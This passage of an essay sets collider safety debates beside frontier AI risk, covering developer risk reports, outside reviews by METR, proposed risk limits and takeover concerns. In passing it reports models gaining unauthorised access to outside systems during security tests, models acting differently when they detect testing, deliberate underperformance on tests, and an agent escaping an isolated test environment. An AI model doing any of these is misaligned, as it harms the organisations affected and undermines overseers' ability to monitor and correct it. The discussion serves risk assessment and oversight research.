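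Johnson argued that agencies that want a project are likely to judge such risks badly, and that politicians are unlikely to correct them when the danger sounds like science fiction. He wanted courts to hear these cases without deferring to the agency's judgement. His argument is more persuasive for pathogens than for colliders, because laboratory accidents have happened many times and a judge can learn from the record.

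### Johnson's tests

Since a judge can't check the physics, Johnson proposed that the court ask four questions about the people and the process behind it.

1. **Could the underlying theory be wrong?** A new or fast-changing theory deserves less trust than an old one.
2. **Could the work contain mistakes?** A long argument with many assumptions has more places for them.
3. **Could honest people have fooled themselves?** Groupthink, tight schedules and money already spent all make this more likely.
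4. **Could self-interest have influenced the reviewers?** A court can look at who paid them and what they stood to lose.

Johnson pointed out that physicists had changed their reasons for dismissing black holes. In 1999 they said that no foreseeable collider could make them. In 2003 they said that any black holes would evaporate, but the next year William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold wrote that evaporation was still an open question. Johnson overstates the change that followed when he says that CERN abandoned the evaporation argument. Ellis and colleagues still expected any black holes to evaporate before they reached the detector walls, and used the evidence from stars in case this was wrong. Unruh told *The New York Times* that critics had missed his point and that physics would have to be very weird for the holes to survive.

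Giddings and Mangano's safety case had a weakness in its data. It used eight white dwarfs, and for five of them it cited a single paper from 2007. The astronomers who measured those stars did not know that anyone would use their results to judge the safety of a collider, and might have taken more care if they had.

For the third, Johnson wanted courts to use their power to demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which might reveal doubts that people had kept to themselves. As an example of physicists misled by their expectations, he cited researchers looking for single quarks. They obtained the electric charges that theory predicted, but the pattern disappeared when they hid the true values from themselves until the analysis was finished. Some of his evidence about CERN is much weaker. At the August 2008 talk, Ellis asked anyone who thought microscopic black holes would be stable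 to raise a hand, and joked that he was holding a laser. Johnson took this joke as a sign that dissent was unwelcome.

Johnson tentatively concluded that the case looked "unpromising for CERN", though he took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, he later added another test, comparing what scientists say about their own experiments with what they say about other people's risks. The physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from LHC black holes "essentially nonexistent". Writing about the financial crisis, she warned that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest, and that unlikely events matter when they could do enough damage. Johnson thought this warning applied to her statement about the LHC. Randall admitted that she saw the tension and didn't quite know how to resolve it. She could have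 replied that financial crashes, unlike the disappearance of planets, happen regularly.

All these tests measure how far to trust the reviewers, but a safety review can be untrustworthy even when the experiment is harmless. Almost any large experiment at the edge of knowledge has new theory, complicated arguments, a schedule and experts who want it to succeed. A judge who applied the tests strictly might find serious questions about all such experiments. Johnson saw this danger and didn't want courts to become puppets of anyone who objected to a project too complicated for a judge to understand. His tests seem more useful for deciding when a laboratory should have to pay for an independent review than when it should have to switch off its machine.

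### Red teams and blue teams

Calogero had already suggested a format for such a review when he wrote about RHIC. A "blue team" would assess the danger as objectively as it could, while a "red team" would play devil's advocate and try to prove that the experiment was dangerous. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg later recommended something similar. Kent asked instead for experts with no stake in the experiment to take part, and for the research to be done and an acceptable limit on the risk agreed well before anyone planned to start the machine.

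Calogero's proposal for a red team is easier to carry out in a field where almost everyone knows everyone else, because the team needs physicists who are good at finding flaws, and they don't have to be strangers to CERN. The role would also protect them, since physicists assigned to attack the safety case can raise doubts without seeming to be cranks. Kent and Plaga did some of this work unpaid, but only after the laboratories had published their conclusions, and nobody was obliged to answer them.

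Neither laboratory used opposed teams. In 2007 CERN gave the risk assessment to a single group, mostly its own theorists, and then asked a second panel to check the result. No laboratory seems to have set up opposed teams for any collider now running or planned. Sokolov and Pshirkov's 2016 study of black holes at a 100 TeV collider was an ordinary research paper.

The upgraded LHC gives little reason to start this process, because it will make more collisions but at no higher energy than CERN's reviewers considered in 2008. The proton version of the Future Circular Collider gives a stronger reason. Cosmic rays hitting the Earth have produced the equivalent of only about five of its programmes, so its safety case would rest much more heavily on theory and evidence from distant stars. It is also decades from running, which leaves time to appoint both teams and agree on a limit before anyone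 has built the machine and has an interest in defending it.

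## What the case implies for frontier AI

Some writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the collider debate. *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben's essay on the risks of general AI, opens with CERN's physicists about to switch on the LHC. Max Tegmark, who calculated with Bostrom how often a doomsday catastrophe could strike the Earth, now warns that AI could cause one.

The worry is about frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and the superintelligent systems that may follow. Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that people could, perhaps soon, build a machine far better than any human at the skills needed to take over the world. Unless its developers align it, which means giving it goals that match human values, it may put other goals ahead of human welfare.

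Physicists could check their fears by looking at the Moon and the stars, which have survived cosmic-ray collisions. To do the same for AI, someone would have to find many earlier intelligent systems that were at least as capable as the next model, resembled it in the ways that matter, and did no visible harm.

### The search for a natural counterpart

Human beings are one candidate for AI's equivalent of cosmic rays. Evolution has produced more than 100 billion people, and none, however intelligent, has wiped out the rest. That satisfies the second premise of the cosmic-ray argument, which requires many trials, but not the first, which requires trials at least as powerful as the new experiment. Häggström argues that humans are products of an imperfect process and are nowhere near the highest intelligence possible. If so, people are like cosmic rays below the LHC's energy, and no number of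 them would put an upper bound on the risk above it. The third premise, that the natural products behave like the experiment's, is also doubtful, because an AI can run as thousands of copies and a person can't.

The comparison looks worse if the trial is the whole human species. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the smarter species tends to dominate, and he pointed to which species is in the cages at a zoo. The arrival of human intelligence was hardly harmless to other species. This is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, and no evidence that it is safe, because it is a single trial that resembles AI only loosely. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce in competition with other animals, whereas developers choose what to train a model to do.

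The record of models already in use is a better candidate, and people who assess AI risk rely on it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, extends the argument to newer models, citing experience with earlier ones as a reason to think that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is unlikely.

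METR's version is sounder because it concerns a single model, so the trials resemble what comes next. The first premise fails again once developers apply the record to a more capable model. Anthropic lists this weakness among the report's limitations, saying that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that "it has all gone quite well so far", but he expected the challenge to get harder as models improve.

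Frontier AI also has far fewer trials than conversations. A popular model's millions of conversations all involve the same trained system, so each model counts as only one independent test of whether training produces a dangerous system. If 30 models had caused no catastrophe, the rule that bounds collider risks would still allow a risk of about 10% for the next one, even if it were no more capable than the others.

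The fourth and fifth premises are that harm would be visible and that nobody sees any. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and the company did not find the fourth case, from January 2026, until August. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

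None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and the larger search is reassuring about anything that leaves an obvious trace, but a more capable model might leave less of one. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report warned that a model might behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, which cosmic rays and strangelets can't do. The first claim in Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight in this way. If that is wrong, a lack of visible misbehaviour is much weaker evidence of safety.

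Alien civilisations are a third candidate. Some may have built superintelligent AI long ago, and astronomers have seen no sign of it. But nobody knows whether there have been billions of such trials or none. An AI that killed its makers and stayed on their planet would also be invisible from Earth, so the lack of any sign is compatible with AI destroying every civilisation that builds it. An AI that spread at almost the speed of light would, like vacuum decay, arrive with almost no warning. The Earth's survival is evidence that few such AIs have expanded through our part of the universe. But if hardly any civilisations have built superintelligent AI, it could still be very likely to kill its makers.

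### Percentages instead of billionths

There is no natural record of advanced AI to count, so people have mostly relied on expert opinion. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites a survey of 738 AI experts, conducted before today's models existed. The median respondent gave a 5% probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Some people who work on newer systems give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control.

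Dar, De Rújula and Heinz's main supernova bound for RHIC was 2×10⁻⁸ over ten years. A 5% risk is 2.5 million times larger, and this ratio understates the contrast because the bound is an upper limit on the collider risk, while the 5% is a typical survey respondent's estimate. But a sceptic could check each step of the bound, which came from counting nuclei and exploding stars. Survey answers can't be checked that way, and the true AI risk could be far from 5% in either direction.

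Experts also disagree about what the danger is. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic problem is the power that superintelligence would give people, including an easier way to make dangerous technologies. He thinks many people find a rogue AI implausible and therefore wrongly dismiss the whole risk.

The possibility that the argument is wrong also matters less when the estimated risk is this high. Ord and colleagues noted that such doubt even lowers very high estimates. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity. As an illustration, if his reasoning had a 50% chance of being wrong, and the risk were 5% in that case, the overall figure would fall to about 48%, which is much lower but still high.

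### "Big Bang, Low Bar"

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Huw Price, a philosopher who used to direct research on existential risk at Cambridge, argues that people should take such risks seriously without first agreeing on how probable they are. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with the harm AI does now. His title is a slogan for the risk management rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

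Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice to delay the launch, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times and two were lost, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

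Price infers that the two sides of the AI debate have different burdens of proof. A hospital emergency room accepts many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so much worse. Likewise, someone who wants to set aside the danger from AI should estimate the chance that they are wrong, then ask whether that chance is low enough when everyone's life is at stake.

An obvious objection is that this would let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and the German court that rejected Schröter's complaint about the LHC had a similar worry. Price finds the objection reasonable and says any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. But he thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that experts claim are "very far from tiny".

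He is right that taking a 5% risk seriously requires no exotic reasoning. People would refuse to board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing, and nobody would call that a case of Pascal's mugging. But his answer depends on the claimed probabilities being roughly right, and a critic who thinks the true figure is one in a billion could still raise that objection. The critic would then have to defend the one in a billion, which is very hard without something to count, as physicists could count cosmic ray collisions.

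Price also suggested a crude ceiling on acceptable risk. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight, and he proposed this as the most that anyone might accept from AI that could end the species. By his principle, the limit should be far lower, because a plane crash kills hundreds at most. If an accident kills 150 people and AI could kill eight billion, the limit would have to be about 2×10⁻¹⁵ to keep expected deaths the same. This is close to the yearly limit of 10⁻¹⁵ that Kent derived from the rules for nuclear waste.

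### Proposed limits for AI

Other proposed limits are far looser. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson invented the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Häggström reports that Aaronson set his own at 2%. The table shows what several of these limits would mean for a population of eight billion.

| Limit | Probability of killing everyone | Expected deaths |
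|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, for AI development as a whole | 2% | 160 million |
| Compton's reported limit for the atomic bomb | 3×10⁻⁶ | 24,000 |
| Price's ceiling for AI | 10⁻⁷ | 800 |
| Kent's limit for colliders, per year | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000008 |

Aaronson's reason is that many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. This argument resembles the asteroid test but is better, because advanced AI might reduce the other dangers, for example by helping to prevent a pandemic or a war. If it lowered other extinction risks by more than 2%, building it would improve humanity's chances of survival. Nobody has shown that it would, and AI might also make some of those risks worse.

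Häggström says only that his own limit is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he judges to be a double-digit percentage. He calculates that even a one-in-a-million risk from releasing a single model would mean 8,000 expected deaths, but he is wary of relying only on multiplication when the probabilities are so small. He also warns against applying a Faust parameter to each release separately, because if every new model carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

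In 2025 Tegmark and three of his students at MIT asked AI companies to calculate the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control before they build superintelligence. They named this probability the "Compton constant". News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, an archived news article, describes the proposal. It gives Compton's own limit as one in three million, a ninth of the three in a million that Pearl Buck published. Tegmark told reporters that it isn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He hoped that if several companies agreed on a method and published their results, there would be political pressure to act on them.

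The name "Compton constant" is slightly unfortunate, since Bethe said that Compton had made his figure up. The scientists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the air had a theory to calculate with, but AI developers have no equivalent theory of how they might lose control, so a Compton constant would rest largely on judgement. Publishing it would still expose its assumptions to criticism. But the constant would leave out the danger that worries Nielsen most, that people will use an obedient AI to do terrible things.

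On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting capability instead of probability. Their essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

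OpenAI suggested perplexity as the shared measure. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N words that actually follow, its perplexity is (p₁p₂…p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gives each of those words a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of ten, the same as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words each time.

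This resembles Plaga's suggestion that CERN raise the LHC's energy in steps and check for signs of danger at each one. But collision energy is a better guide to danger than perplexity, because a collision can't make a particle that needs more energy than is available. No known law connects a perplexity score with what a model can do in the world. Giving a model new tools, or more time to work, can make it more dangerous without changing its score.

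Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair for now, although requiring proof of safeguards could become a real limit if someone other than the developer judged the proof. Kent wanted people to agree on a standard before anyone built the collider. OpenAI is asking for an agreement but hasn't supplied the standard, and says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

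Häggström thinks AI companies need democratic consent, though he wouldn't give each person a veto, because that would stop nearly all technological progress. Democratic consent would require elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in 2025 that neither condition was met.

### Developers' reports and outside reviewers

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources without human help, and that more research was needed to characterise such risks. Häggström found this eerily similar to the end of the Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere, which also called for further work.

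Developers have since written much longer reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from the company's models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about it, notes that the rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low". Nobody can multiply these verbal ratings by a population or compare them with a limit like Price's. The August report also contains a review by Claude, which understands the subject but is hardly independent.

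At Anthropic, as at CERN, the people who want the project write the safety case. But Anthropic also asks METR to review its reports, and in May 2026 METR found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was very low. METR also published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No outside body had a comparable role at the LHC.

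METR's review of the August report's section on misalignment appeared in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers relied only on the company's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight.

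An argument that an AI is safe because its abilities are limited lasts only until the next big improvement. As Johnson observed, the RHIC reviewers' assurance about black holes didn't last either, but physicists could then use evidence from stars. AI developers would have to show that their safeguards and training work, which is the part METR found least convincing.

The time available may be short. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

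METR's access has improved. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reported that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their analysis. The company can still remove confidential information. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk.

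METR is more independent than CERN's reviewers, but outsiders are less able to check its work. Kent found the RHIC reviewers' mistake because they had published their numbers. A reader who suspects a similar mistake in METR's assessment can't repeat the reasoning when most of the important evidence is missing.

### A false alarm, and the cost of waiting

The collider case is also a warning to people who fear AI. RHIC ran for 25 years without causing a disaster. If its critics had won, physicists would have lost much knowledge to avoid a danger that almost certainly never existed. In *Unknown unknowns*, Crease (2016) wrote that people who invoke unknown dangers to argue for closing colliders do a disservice to science. The same complaint would be fair against anyone who opposed AI only because something unforeseen might go wrong.

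Past false alarms are a reason for some scepticism about new ones. *On AI Doom*, a blog post, considers the argument that if every generation had good reasons to expect the end of the world, it would be rational to disregard today's fears. Its author replies that scientifically serious fears of human extinction began only with nuclear weapons. The record is therefore short, and even five false alarms in a row would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a 45% chance that the next alarm is real. The record also could never include a true alarm, because nobody would be left to compile it.

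Another difference is that hardly any physicists feared the colliders, whereas many of the people worried about AI are building it. In September 2026, Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and said that AI was becoming harder to understand and control (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI*, 2026). Insiders can be wrong or have motives of their own, but nobody can dismiss their concern as ignorance of the technology.

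Delaying frontier AI by a year would do much more harm than delaying RHIC by a year would have done, because it might postpone medical treatments and not just physics papers. About 60 million people die each year. If a more advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, waiting a year would mean 600,000 more deaths. The delay would save more people now alive than that only if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least one in 13,000. That is a very small reduction for someone who puts the risk at 5%. For someone who puts it at one in a million, even eliminating the risk would not justify waiting a year unless future generations count too.

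Waiting lowers the risk only if people use the time well and competitors also wait. No rival was racing CERN to switch on a similar machine, so leaving the LHC off would have removed whatever danger it posed. An AI company that stops alone may simply fall behind. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in 2023 that preventing superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, published by TechRepublic, asks whether governments and competing developers can agree on limits before commercial and national-security pressure makes slowing down too difficult. These are strong reasons for a shared rule but weaker reasons for any one company to carry on, since every company can make the same excuse.

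AI has a large advantage over colliders because it can fail in small ways first. A dangerous strangelet would have given no useful warning, so physicists had to rule out a disaster in advance from theory and astronomical evidence. A misaligned model may break into the wrong computer or cheat on a test long before any model can do something irreversible. AI developers have no settled theory to rely on, but they can run experiments on weaker models, study the failures, change the training and try again.

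Häggström doubts that testing will be enough. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and people have kept discovering new abilities in models for months after their release. A model might also deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous skills, so the results are reliable only if the model is already trustworthy. Proceeding in steps helps when the warning signs come early enough and somebody stops to deal with them. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from an isolated test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".
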